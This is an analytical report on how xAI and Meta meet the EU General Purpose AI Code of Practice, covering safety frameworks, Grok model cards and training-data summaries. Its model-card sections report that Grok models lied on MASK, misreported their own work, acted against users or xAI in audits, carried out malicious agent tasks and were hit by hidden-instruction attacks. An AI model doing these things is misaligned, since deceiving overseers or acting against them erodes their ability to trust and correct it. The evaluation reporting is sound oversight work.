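xAI promises a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year, the same minimum interval that BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives for risk assessment under the Code. Between these assessments it "may" run smaller evaluations, for instance after a serious incident or when it releases an updated model. That leaves more discretion than the Code does, because signatories normally have to update the Model Report on their most capable models every six months.

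### What the June 2026 text leaves out

The framework contains most of the Code's headings, but several have little under them.

| What the Code asks for | What xAI's public text provides |
|---|---|
| Assessment of four specified risks | Sections on three of them |
| A search for other systemic risks | A procedure, but no further risk |
| State-of-the-art evaluations | A list of methods, but no named test |
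| Measurable risk tiers, at least one not yet reached | A reference to "the risk tiers", but no definition |
| A safety margin | A promise of one, with no size or method |
| Forecasts of when models will reach higher tiers | Nothing |
| Outside evaluators, with exceptions | No commitment |
| Clear responsibility inside the company | "Risk owners", but no named posts or board role |

The framework mentions harmful manipulation only in its introduction and its list of domains. The sections after the list cover CBRN (a), loss of control (b) and cyber offence (c), and the part on safeguards does not mention manipulation. xAI describes its general safeguards mainly as ways of blocking the critical steps towards an attack. Even if manipulation counts as a form of malicious use, it is hard to see what the equivalent step would be in a campaign that slowly misleads voters. Meta has the same gap,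 but it is harder to excuse in xAI's case because xAI, unlike Meta, promised to assess manipulation under the Code, and because Grok also answers users in public on X, a large social network.

The text mentions risk tiers once. xAI will "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when it decides whether to accept a risk, but the text does not define any tiers. The next paragraph explains how xAI decides "whether a threshold has been reached" but gives no threshold. The text also drops both numerical limits from 2025, the names of the tests, and the list of restricted steps in biology and chemistry. CSET considers fixing tiers in advance a critical safeguard, but outsiders cannot check whether xAI did this because they have never seen the tiers.

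xAI does not seem to have dropped the old limits because its models were failing them. Grok 4.5, released a week after the new framework took effect, refused 97.9% of dangerous biology queries and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry queries in xAI's later tests. It therefore failed to refuse:

100% − 97.9% = 2.1% and 100% − 96.7% = 3.3%

Both results are below the old limit of 5%, though the questions were different. The limits were also narrow, and the one for dishonesty was very lenient. But anyone could compare the limits with a published result, and xAI did not replace them. Although Meta refused the whole Code, it publishes example scores for several risks, so its framework is closer to the Code on this point than xAI's.

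xAI also removed most of what it had written about outsiders. The 2025 versions mentioned independent cyber tests, named the partners for biology and said that xAI might give vetted outside testers unredacted information. The June version refers to "human expert red-teaming" (deliberate attempts by people to make the model misbehave) without saying that the experts come from outside the company. The protections for employees who raise concerns are gone too.

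xAI says it may identify risks outside the four domains, but it does not discuss any, not even harm from the kind of images that led the Commission to investigate X over Grok. METR's example framework, which a signatory could adapt, has headings for forecasts of higher tiers and for the effectiveness of safeguards. xAI's framework has no forecasts and no method for measuring whether its safeguards work well enough.

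Despite these omissions, xAI may have kept its commitments, because the tiers may be in the unredacted copy it must send the AI Office. But xAI does not indicate in the June text that it withheld anything, whereas in both 2025 versions it warned that it might redact what it published.

### Which Grok models had a safety report

xAI reports test results in documents that it calls model cards or system cards. On its website, xAI's *Trust & Safety* page promises "detailed model cards for each of our frontier models". Several of the cards were late.

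| Model | Available to users | Date of card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | By 17 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | Nearly five weeks or more |
| Grok 4.1 | Date unclear | 17 November 2025 | Unclear |
| Grok 4.20 | Beta version by 2 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Five weeks or more |
| Grok 4.3 | Preview on Google Cloud from 27 May 2026 | None found | Unclear |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | Six days |
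| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | None |

The missing report on Grok 4 drew criticism at once. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted the omission with Musk's long-standing warnings about the dangers of AI. She wrote that other leading companies had published such reports late, but xAI appeared to have skipped the step. xAI said it had evaluated the model internally but gave no details. The model card it eventually published has the same date as the August framework. The delay broke neither the Code nor the Act, because xAI had released Grok 4 before it signed the Code and before the Act's duties applied.

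That excuse does not apply to Grok 4.20. Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, described the beta as already rolling out on 2 March, five weeks before the card. xAI may have published a card for Grok 4.3, its "latest flagship model" according to Google Cloud's *Grok 4.3* page, but none has been found.

xAI faced the same criticism again over Grok 4.5, a model that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July. Forkast, a trade publication, complained that the model had launched with "no safety benchmarks of any kind" and pointed to the detailed documents that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. The criticism was fair at launch, but xAI published the card within a week. There is no known reply from xAI.

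A late model card does not prove that the Model Report was late, because the public card and the confidential report are separate documents. The Code can allow 15 business days for the full report, so a six-day delay, as with Grok 4.5's card, would be within the limit. The five-week delay for the Grok 4.20 beta would exceed it if the beta was on the EU market and the AI Office waited as long for the report as the public did for the card.

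xAI published on time for Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which also covers the newer model and uses the company's new trading name, gives 12 August as the date Grok 4.6 went on the EU market. The card has the same date. The Commission's power to enforce the rules had begun ten days earlier, which may have encouraged xAI to publish on time, though one release is too few to tell. xAI revised the card five days after publishing it, correcting its results on hacking requests, self-harm and honesty, among others. The change log omits the old figures, so readers cannot tell how large the errors were.

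### Whether the cards apply the framework

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) refers to the August framework and describes the input filters that block requests about biological and chemical weapons. The next card is the fullest on safety. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company tests for CBRN risk, cyber offence, manipulation and loss of control. Outside evaluators tried an early version of the model, some to probe its refusals and others to look for deception and scheming, but xAI neither names them nor reports what they found.

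The 2025 framework's two thresholds still applied to Grok 4.20. The model lied in 27% of cases on MASK, down from 43% for Grok 4 and well below the 50% limit. For the other threshold, xAI should have reported how many restricted biology and chemistry queries the system answered. Instead, xAI says only that the filter refuses "almost all" direct requests on these subjects. The model probably met this threshold too, but xAI gives no figure to confirm it.

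Some of the worst results were on tests for which xAI had never set a limit. Without any jailbreak, Grok 4.20 carried out 30% of the openly malicious tasks in AgentHarm, a test of requests such as fraud and harassment. Attackers who hid instructions in material the model was reading succeeded 33% of the time. xAI still concluded that, with safeguards, the model posed no significantly greater risk than its predecessors. That may be true, but earlier Grok models are an easy standard to meet. Microsoft's *Grok 4.20 Reasoning* page states that Microsoft's own tests found the model less safe than others it had evaluated and offered on its Azure cloud service. The finding is more credible because Microsoft sells the model and has a commercial reason to recommend it.

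xAI's reasoning about cyberattacks was also weak. It argued that Grok 4.20 did not exceed "the current frontier of capabilities" and therefore did not substantially increase the risk. A model can be dangerous without being the best, and Meta abandoned a similar way of discounting risk the same month.

xAI tested for manipulation by having one model try to trick another into saying a codeword. Grok 4.20 won 8% of these games, and xAI called the test "particularly simple". According to the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), appropriate measures will often have to meet at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. A codeword game cannot conclusively rule out the risk of a manipulation campaign aimed at millions of people. xAI ran this test before its framework listed manipulation as a risk, and the model cards published since then contain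 no manipulation tests.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) came out two weeks after the new framework took effect and does not mention it. The card describes the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry as "sub-threshold" without giving a threshold. It also calls the MASK result a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result", although passing MASK had been a condition of release until the end of June. The revised card, dated 20 July 2026, changes none of this.

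The revision did correct a misleading comparison of hacking ability. In the first version, Grok 4.5 led the CyberGym test with 80.4%, partly because xAI gave Claude Opus 4.8, which had refused the tasks, a score of zero. The revision used scores for models without safeguards. Opus scored 78.1%, and two newly added models scored higher than Grok.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) states that the June framework "defines the capability thresholds" and that Grok 4.6 scores below them on knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. The published framework defines no capability thresholds. Either they are in a confidential version, xAI set them somewhere else, or the statement is wrong. In the first two cases, the AI Office could check the claim, but the public could not.

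The missing numbers matter because Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, well above the human baseline of 22% given in xAI's card on Grok 4.20. Meta's Muse Spark scored 49.7%, and Meta could not rule out that it would substantially contribute to a biological or chemical attack. The two companies may have run the test differently, and Meta based its rating mainly on other tests, but xAI should still explain why a higher score counts as safe. It says the model offers "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor", which leaves out people with little training, who have the most to gain from a model with expert knowledge.

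The published safeguards are stronger than that reasoning. In xAI's own tests, Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous biology and chemistry query, and it complied with 0.04% of requests under standard jailbreaks and 1.0% under longer attacks. On StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, compliance rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. Unnamed outside evaluators tested the cyber capabilities of a version without restrictions and confirmed xAI's findings. xAI says the improvements over Grok 4.5 are mostly useful for defence and not for complete attacks, but it publishes no score for a complete attack on a network, which Irregular tested for Meta.

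xAI has reported less evidence on loss of control as its models have become more capable. For Grok 4.20, it ran an automated audit that put the model in situations designed to tempt it to misbehave. The model acted against its user in 14% of the relevant cases and against xAI in 4%, both lower than for Grok 4. The cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 report no such audit, even though the June framework promises simulated deployments in controlled environments. They do report dishonesty rates on the MASK benchmark, 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.9% for Grok 4.6. But xAI had changed the scoring so that obvious role-play no longer counts as lying, so these figures cannot be compared with the earlier 27%. In a separate test of whether Grok 4.5 truthfully reports the work it has done, only 84% of its claims were fully true. xAI lists that result under coding ability, although false reports from a model would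 also make it harder to supervise.

The Grok 4.6 card also describes an experiment relevant to this risk, in which xAI asked an early version of the model to speed up the software that runs it. In five hours the model tried 297 changes and proposed seven, three of which xAI now uses in its public service. The gains were at most about 3%. xAI presents the experiment as progress towards models that help build their successors, and does not discuss whether such models would be harder to control.

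### The eleven months and the promise of good faith

The promise of good faith in the European Commission's *General FAQ* covers signatories that do not carry out every commitment "immediately after signing". The Commission made this allowance because the Code was very new and some measures, such as those on cybersecurity, take time.

xAI can make a reasonable case that this covered it. The Code was three weeks old when the company announced that it would sign, and its August framework already dealt with three of the four specified risks, if unevenly. It may also have given the AI Office a confidential framework based on the Code long before June 2026. In that case, the eleven months measure only how long the public waited.

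Lack of time is a poor explanation for the public delay, however. Better protection for model weights may require new equipment and staff, but a framework only has to be written. METR had updated its Code-based template by 13 August 2025, a week before the date on xAI's own framework. In December xAI revised the framework for California and still did not mention the Code it had signed. The June version took effect about a month before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Both revisions came shortly before a legal deadline, which suggests that xAI responded more to enforceable law than to having signed the Code, although two dates are not much evidence.

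The promise has no end date, but "immediately after signing" hardly fits June 2026, and fits the months since even less. The promise also concerns commitments that a signatory has not yet fully carried out, so it offers little protection for a framework that xAI presents as finished. The AI Office can raise the missing tiers without first settling what Article 55 requires, because xAI committed to them when it signed. The office can ask for the thresholds that the Grok 4.6 card mentions and check whether xAI set them before testing the model.

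## Training-data summaries and copyright policies at Meta and xAI

Each company designs its own safety framework and model cards, but Meta and xAI must summarise their training data using the same public template as signatories such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One question on the template is whether the developer has signed the Code.

### What the template requires

The European Commission published its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) on 24 July 2025, two weeks after the Code. The template is meant to help copyright holders, people whose personal data a developer may have used, researchers and others exercise their rights. The summary must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning.

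| Subject | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Model | Each version covered, any earlier model it builds on, and the date of its EU release |
| Amount of data | One of three ranges for each type; the top range for text starts at 10 trillion tokens |
| Public datasets | A name and link for each large one, meaning more than 3% of the public data of that type |
| Licensed data | Whether the developer has licences, and for which types of data |
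| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Crawled data | The crawlers' names, purpose and behaviour, the period, the types of site and the main domain names |
| User data | Whether the developer trained on chats or on data from its other services, and which services |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it |
| Other sources | A description, for instance of data labelled by people |
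| Copyright opt-outs | Whether the developer has signed the Code's commitments on opt-outs, and what it does to respect them |
| Illegal content | A general description of how the developer avoids or removes it |

The list of domain names is the most useful item for a publisher that wants to know whether a developer used its site. A large developer must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it took from them. If it crawled two million domains, it would have to list:

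0.10 × 2,000,000 = 200,000 domains

The Commission therefore allows developers to publish the list as a separate file. It also recommends, but does not require, that they tell rights holders on request whether they used a site not on the list.

The Commission's template doesn't require developers to identify individual works or disclose the exact mix of sources. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for accepting broad ranges instead of precise figures. Maynard's July 2026 comparison, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, supports this criticism. It found Google's Gemini 3 Pro in the same range for text as an open model with only three billion parameters. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that such rules will not make companies accountable while their practices and reasons remain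 hidden. The template leaves some of these out, since developers don't have to explain how they select data to make a model more capable.

The summary is due by the day the model goes on the EU market. After further training, the developer must update it every six months, or sooner if the new data significantly changes the summary. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly and fine developers that have not, but it will not check individual works. A developer that obtained all its data lawfully could still break this rule by leaving out required information, and a complete summary does not make the training lawful.

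### Meta's summary for Muse Spark

The second version of Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark is dated 8 July 2026. Meta writes that date as 7/8/26, although the template puts the day first, and gives the model's EU release date as 4/8/26. A European reader could easily read the release date as 4 August, but Meta launched the model on 8 April.

It is also unclear which models the summary covers. Meta names only "Muse Spark", which launched in April 2026, but says it collected training data up to June. The data collected after the launch can't have gone into that model. Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1 the day after it updated the summary, so the update probably covers 1.1 as well. But the template requires a unique identifier for each version, and Meta elsewhere describes 1.1 as a separate release within the Muse Spark family. The summary has no link to its first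 version, so a reader can't see what changed or whether Meta published that version by launch day.

Meta reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the same for images and video combined, and the same again for audio. The template counts images by number, and audio and video by the hour. For audio, this makes little practical difference. The top range begins at one million hours, and 10 trillion tokens would amount to only that much if each second of sound took:

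10 trillion ÷ (1 million × 3,600) ≈ 2,800 tokens

AI models normally use far fewer, so Meta is almost certainly in the top range. For images and video, however, the combined figure doesn't show how much of each Meta used.

Meta's answers on crawling are much less informative. It says it used web crawlers, but it links to a page for developers instead of naming the crawlers and the main domains. A link would be acceptable if it led to the list of domains. But the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reported on 7 August in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no developer had indicated which specific websites it crawled. The lab had assessed Meta's summary by then.

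Meta gives the same link when it has to explain how it respects copyright opt-outs. It answers "No" to the question about the Code, says its policy is to provide information about its crawlers on the developer page, and adds that the page may change from time to time. If a newspaper blocked Meta's crawler in March 2025 and wanted to know whether Meta left its articles out of Muse Spark's training data, it would need to know which crawlers Meta used then and which signals they obeyed. A page about Meta's current crawlers might not include that information. In another field, Meta says its crawlers are designed to respect "standard web protocols". These could include robots.txt, but Meta does not name them.

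Meta's answers are clearest about user data. It trained the model on people's conversations with it and on data from services "like Facebook and Instagram". Meta names no public dataset and attributes its synthetic data to "a collection of generative AI models", although the Commission asks for the names of any of these models that are on the market. Meta also answers "No" to the question about other sources, which include data labelled by people. Yet it says outside contractors and its own staff "enriched" the training data, which sounds like labelling.

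The summary links to a general page about training data, where Meta says that whether copyright protects any of the data it uses depends on the nature of the data and the relevant laws. That is true of any dataset and gives rights holders no information they can act on.

### xAI's summaries for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6

xAI dated its first summary for Grok 4.5 8 July 2026, six days before the date it gives for the model's EU release. The release date also puts xAI's model card in a better light. The card came six days after the launch reported in the press, but on the day xAI says it placed the model on the EU market.

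SpaceXAI, then still called xAI, followed the template more closely than Meta. It reported the top range for text, images, audio and video, used the prescribed units, and described each type of data separately. The text it listed included scientific writing, legal documents, social media posts and source code. It also gave the crawling period, January 2024 to June 2026, and called its crawler "xAI Web Crawler", but did not specify whether site owners should use that name in robots.txt to block it.

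Like Meta, xAI named no public datasets and gave no list of domains. It listed only categories of sites, such as research repositories, patent databases and community sites, so publishers cannot tell from these categories whether xAI used their sites.

xAI could point out that the Commission's notice calls for domains in a "summarised narrative form". But a footnote in the same notice explains that developers must list actual names, such as "example.com", and so does the template. The categories may be a fair summary in the ordinary sense of the word, but they are not what the Commission requires.

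On copyright, the first version said that xAI "respects opt-out signals", but its only example was X users who had opted out of training. That setting helps people who post their own work on X, but not a photographer whose pictures someone else posted there or a newspaper that publishes on its own site.

The second version, from 12 August 2026, also covers Grok 4.6, a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI adds that it respects instructions not to use crawled web pages for training its models, though it doesn't specify which kinds of instruction its crawler recognises. It also says that it uses the US Trade Representative's list of "notorious markets" for piracy as "a signal" when deciding which sites to exclude. The new version also lists anonymised data from Cursor, a programming tool, and names one model that generated synthetic data, Grok 4.3. The answer on domains now names one site,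 X, which is xAI's own platform.

These improvements came ten days after enforcement began and five days after the lab published its criticism. Either could have prompted them, or xAI may have had more time. xAI did not fix one problem the lab had pointed out, that the Grok summary did not mention removing child sexual abuse material, which the template names as a type of illegal content to address. The second version still lists only filters, keyword rules and classifiers, which are close to the template's examples.

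Maynard describes the Grok 4.5 summary as xAI's first. xAI had released Grok 4.1, 4.20 and 4.3 between November 2025 and May 2026, after the duty began to apply. If xAI offered them in the EU as new models, each needed a summary by its release. xAI might argue that they were updates of Grok 4, whose summary is not due until August 2027, but it is not known to have done so.

### Why xAI answered "No" about the Code

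xAI's "No" seems to contradict the Commission's list, which includes xAI as a signatory of the Safety and Security chapter. But the template does not simply ask whether a developer has signed the Code. It asks about a Code that "includes commitments to respect reservations of rights" from the exception for text and data mining.

That exception lets people copy works for automated analysis without permission. Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) says it is widely viewed as covering AI training, but a rights holder can opt out by reserving its rights. xAI did not sign the Code's Copyright chapter, which contains the commitments on opt-outs, so "No" is the right answer. "Yes" might have been defensible on a very literal reading, since the Code as a whole includes those commitments, but it would have misled rights holders.

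xAI could have avoided the confusion by using the optional comment field to explain that it had signed one chapter. It left the field empty in both versions, and Maynard took the answer to mean that xAI had not signed the Code at all.

A developer must describe its opt-out measures and make the summary's other disclosures whether or not it has signed the Code of Practice's Copyright chapter. If a signatory's description is vague, a rights holder can still consult the commitments in that chapter. For Meta and xAI, the description is the only statement in the summary on how they treat opt-outs, so a vague one is a more serious problem.

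### What is public about their copyright policies

The Law Society of Ireland's *Clash of the titans* explains that the copyright policy required by the Act must provide for respecting opt-outs, including through state-of-the-art technology. Developers do not have to publish the policy, but the Commission encourages them to link to a summary of it. Neither Meta nor xAI links to one in its training-data summaries, so these provide only indirect evidence of their policies.

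| Measure in the Code's Copyright chapter | Meta, Muse Spark | xAI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Do not bypass paywalls | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Obey robots.txt | "Standard web protocols", with a link to the developer page | Respects instructions against training, with no protocol named |
| Skip sites that persistently infringe copyright | Not mentioned | Uses a US list as "a signal" |
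| Prevent the model from reproducing protected works | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Name a contact for copyright complaints | A general help page | General company addresses |

The template has no question about reproducing protected works or handling complaints, so the last two rows are weak evidence of the companies' actual policies. It does list respect for paywalls and robots.txt as examples of what to describe under crawler behaviour, but xAI says only that its crawler discovers pages, scans them and returns to look for updates.

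xAI's measure on piracy is the most interesting entry because the company had dismissed the copyright provisions as over-reach. A year later it describes a weaker version of one of them. xAI relies on a US government list instead of the findings of European authorities, so it may miss sites that only European courts have ruled against, and it treats the list as one factor in its decision. Still, its reference to sites "recognized as persistently and repeatedly infringing copyright" closely resembles the Code's commitment. xAI may well have used the chapter as a guide without accepting it, though avoiding known piracy sites is also sensible for a company that wants fewer lawsuits.

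Meta and xAI both say they obtained private datasets from third parties, but neither describes how those suppliers respected opt-outs, which the template requires where applicable. A newspaper that successfully blocked both companies' crawlers could still have its articles in a dataset that one of them bought.

To judge whether either company complies, the AI Office would need the company's copyright policy, records of what its crawlers collected, and the opt-out signals in force at the time. It would also need the company's contracts with data suppliers, because the crawler records would not cover data the suppliers collected. It could then sample sites that had opted out and check whether their pages appear in the training data.

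### Documentation for companies that build on the models

The duty to document a model for companies that build on it mattered little in practice for Muse Spark until Meta opened version 1.1 to outside developers in July 2026. Meta's public report on that version gives customers a reasonable picture of what the model can do. It contains test settings and results for coding, health, images, reasoning and tasks the model carries out independently.

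xAI's model card for Grok 4.5 has a short section on capabilities and intended use. xAI calls the model "highly agentic", meaning that it can carry out long tasks with little help, and says it needs half as many steps as other leading models. This reads partly like advertising. The test results elsewhere in the card are more useful. A company that wants Grok to update its accounts, for example, would need to know how often the model misreports its own work.

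Meta and xAI may give customers more information privately, but the Transparency chapter's standard form and 14-day deadline do not bind them. Their public documents could meet part of the legal duty, since the Act's main aim here is for customers to understand the model's capabilities and limits.

The Commission also expects the training-data summaries to help these customers judge how diverse the data is. A company building a chatbot for Latvian pensioners would learn little from Meta's or xAI's summary. Meta says its data includes official EU languages, and xAI claims "substantial representation" of them, but neither gives a figure for Latvian, which the template doesn't require.

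### How researchers grade the summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) published the first systematic assessment of public training-data summaries, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They score each summary for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether readers can find, understand and act on it). They use 242 questions, such as whether the developer gives a contact address. Each answer receives 1, 0.5 or 0 points, and important questions carry more weight. One researcher scores the summary and a second checks the result. They convert the final percentages into grades from A+ to F.

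In January 2026, the researchers first searched for training-data summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. They chose these companies partly as signatories of the Code, although Meta had not signed it. Meta may not have been required to publish a summary yet, because its Llama 4 models came out before August 2025. xAI had less justification for not publishing one, since it had released Grok 4.1 in November 2025.

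The researchers assessed four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft. Apertus, a Swiss open model, scored highest, with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. Microsoft's document on Phi-4 scored 33.3% and 24.5%. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz argued in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (March 2026) that if small teams could publish a good summary, well-funded companies could too.

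That is fair on the whole, but Apertus had an easier task. According to Maynard, it relied on public datasets and did not run its own crawler, so many of the template's questions did not apply to it. Meta, OpenAI and xAI used all six types of source in Maynard's comparison and had much more to describe. But a company with a complicated mix of sources can still name the public datasets it used.

The AI Accountability Lab, where two of the three researchers work, has continued the count:

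| Date of count | Summaries found | Models it considered to lack one |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| 2 December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

Both numbers rose partly because companies kept releasing models, and probably also because of enforcement. Mondaq reports that in late August the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had no summaries. Some companies had already acted just before the Commission gained its powers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, although the model came out in December 2025.

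Meta and xAI were more punctual with their newer models that summer. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its image generator Muse Image is dated 6 July, the day before the EU release. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Voice* (2026) gives 29 July as the date of both the summary and the voice model's release. These dates come from the companies and do not prove when the documents went online.

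### How Meta and xAI compare with signatories

The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists the grades for each model. As of 2 December 2026, they were as follows for six leading developers:

| Developer | Signed the Code? | Transparency | Usefulness | Models listed without a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Safety chapter only | C to C+ | C | 0 |
| Meta | No | C | D+ | 0 |
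| Google | Yes | C+ | C | 14 |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | Yes | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Mistral AI | Yes | C | C | 2 |

Signing the Code appears to make little difference to the quality of these summaries, which no chapter of the Code covers. Grok 4.5 has the same grades as Mistral's models, and Muse Spark has the same grades as most of Anthropic's. The signatories also share some of Meta's and xAI's faults. The lab criticised Google in August for using one summary for a whole family of models, and OpenAI for placing its summary on a general help page where few people would look.

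Small differences between the grades don't mean much. The AI Accountability Lab's detailed assessment of 21 July, *Muse Spark* (2026), gives Meta 53.6% (a C) for transparency and 48.6% (a D+) for usefulness. Those scores are only five points apart, so the scores behind Meta's D+ and xAI's C for usefulness could be similarly close.

In the scores for individual parts of the summary, Meta received 100% for the usefulness of its answers on user data, 24.1% for crawled data and 0% for synthetic and other data. These scores fit the summary, in which Meta names Facebook and Instagram but not the sites it crawled or the models that generated its synthetic data.

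The grades do not measure legal compliance, because the researchers counted optional fields as if they were compulsory. They did this to reward developers who disclose more than they must. A developer that answered every compulsory question perfectly but left the optional fields empty would lose points, so a C does not show that Meta or xAI broke the law. The missing domain names are stronger evidence of a breach, since the template expressly requires them, and signatories also omit them.

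The last column of the table makes Meta and xAI look better than they are. The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and the list omits Grok 4.1, 4.20 and 4.3. It also omits Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3, which Meta released after it last updated the summary in July. Meta may think the summary still covers these two models, but it would then have to name them in the summary and describe any significant new training data.

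## Outside assessments of signatories and non-signatories

Only a comparison of Meta and xAI with full signatories by the same criteria can show whether companies that sign the Code have better safety documentation than those that don't. Two organisations regularly publish such comparisons: the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Full signatories tend to do better in both, but one of them, Mistral AI, does worse than Meta in both.

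### Company frameworks against the Code in November 2025

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the public safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI with the Code's measures. The other three companies it covered, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, had no frameworks. The comparison sheets describe the frameworks without scoring them. They correspond to the winter edition of the institute's AI Safety Index, which Cumming (2025) announced on 2 December in *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*.

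Signatories fell well short of covering all four risks specified in the Code. Only Google DeepMind listed harmful manipulation. Anthropic had considered highly persuasive models but left them out because experts did not yet understand the capability well enough. OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Meta and xAI also left out manipulation, so on this point they were no worse than Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the three leading signatories.

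The gap was wider on governance. Anthropic named its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer as the people who decide on releases, and an OpenAI board committee could reverse the leadership's decision. Meta left the decision to an unspecified "leadership team". The Future of Life Institute found no oversight body in xAI's framework and no mention of audits in Meta's or xAI's. Google DeepMind was weaker on governance than the other two signatories because it mentioned auditing only as an example of a safeguard and had no channel for employees to report concerns.

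The Future of Life Institute found that the companies described their safeguards mostly through examples and general aims. OpenAI's safeguards were illustrative, Anthropic's lacked measurable protocols, and xAI's were not linked to its own thresholds.

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025 and Anthropic's from May, before the Code was final, so signing it cannot explain their better governance. Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, was the only one by a full signatory that came out after the Code, and also the only one that covered manipulation. This suggests the Code may have influenced it, but it is a single case.

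### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. They used public documents available by 3 June 2026 and the companies' answers to a survey. Meta answered the survey, but xAI did not, for the first time since the Index began. The experts could weight the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores, on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

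| Developer | Signed the Code? | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | Yes | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | No | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| Mistral AI | Yes | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The average for the four full signatories is:

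(2.66 + 2.28 + 2.01 + 0.33) ÷ 4 = 1.82

That is half a point above Meta. Without Mistral, the average would be 2.32, so one company accounts for a large part of the result. Mistral received an F for its safety framework because it has not published one. The Code doesn't generally require publication, so the grade doesn't show that Mistral broke its commitments.

The overall grade also covers matters that have little to do with the AI Act, such as military use and whether a company's leaders endorsed a statement against building superintelligence. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether the company signed the Code, so signing itself earns some credit. The grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks are more relevant to Article 55, and they put the six companies in almost the same order as the overall grade.

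The Index's reviewers praised Meta's "strong threat modeling" but criticised it for narrowing the risks it covers, giving its board no stated power over releases and leaving thresholds undisclosed. The first two criticisms fit the text of Meta's framework. The third is too broad, because the Index describes numerical triggers in Meta's cyber section. It is fairer for biology and chemistry, where Meta's example figures measure how often a model refuses rather than what it can do.

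According to the reviewers, almost no company obtains a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay their outside testers. A developer outside the Code, such as Meta, could cite this to argue that fully independent evaluation is not yet the state of the art that Article 55 requires. It would be harder to argue that outside testing itself is unusual, since all three leading signatories use it.

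The Future of Life Institute reported that Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth since the winter edition, while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Meta's rise followed its new framework and the much fuller report on Muse Spark. Likely causes of xAI's fall are its unanswered survey and a new indicator on harmful incidents, since reviewers condemned the use of Grok to make sexual images of real people, including minors. xAI's framework cannot explain the fall, because both editions used the same text from August 2025.

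Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) highlighted another finding, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development. All but Meta are full signatories of the Code. They remain committed under it to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, but signing did not stop them from loosening their public pledges.

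### Stanford's transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much companies disclose about their models, not the quality of their safety work. It gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for disclosure on subjects such as training data, computing power, risk evaluations and usage policies. The average was about 41. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

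| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

Signatories scored slightly higher than non-signatories, mostly because they disclosed more about how customers may use their models. The type of business could explain this gap just as well as the Code. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open than the rest, and three of them, IBM, Writer and Amazon, are signatories. Business customers often ask for documentation before they buy, even if no regulator requires it.

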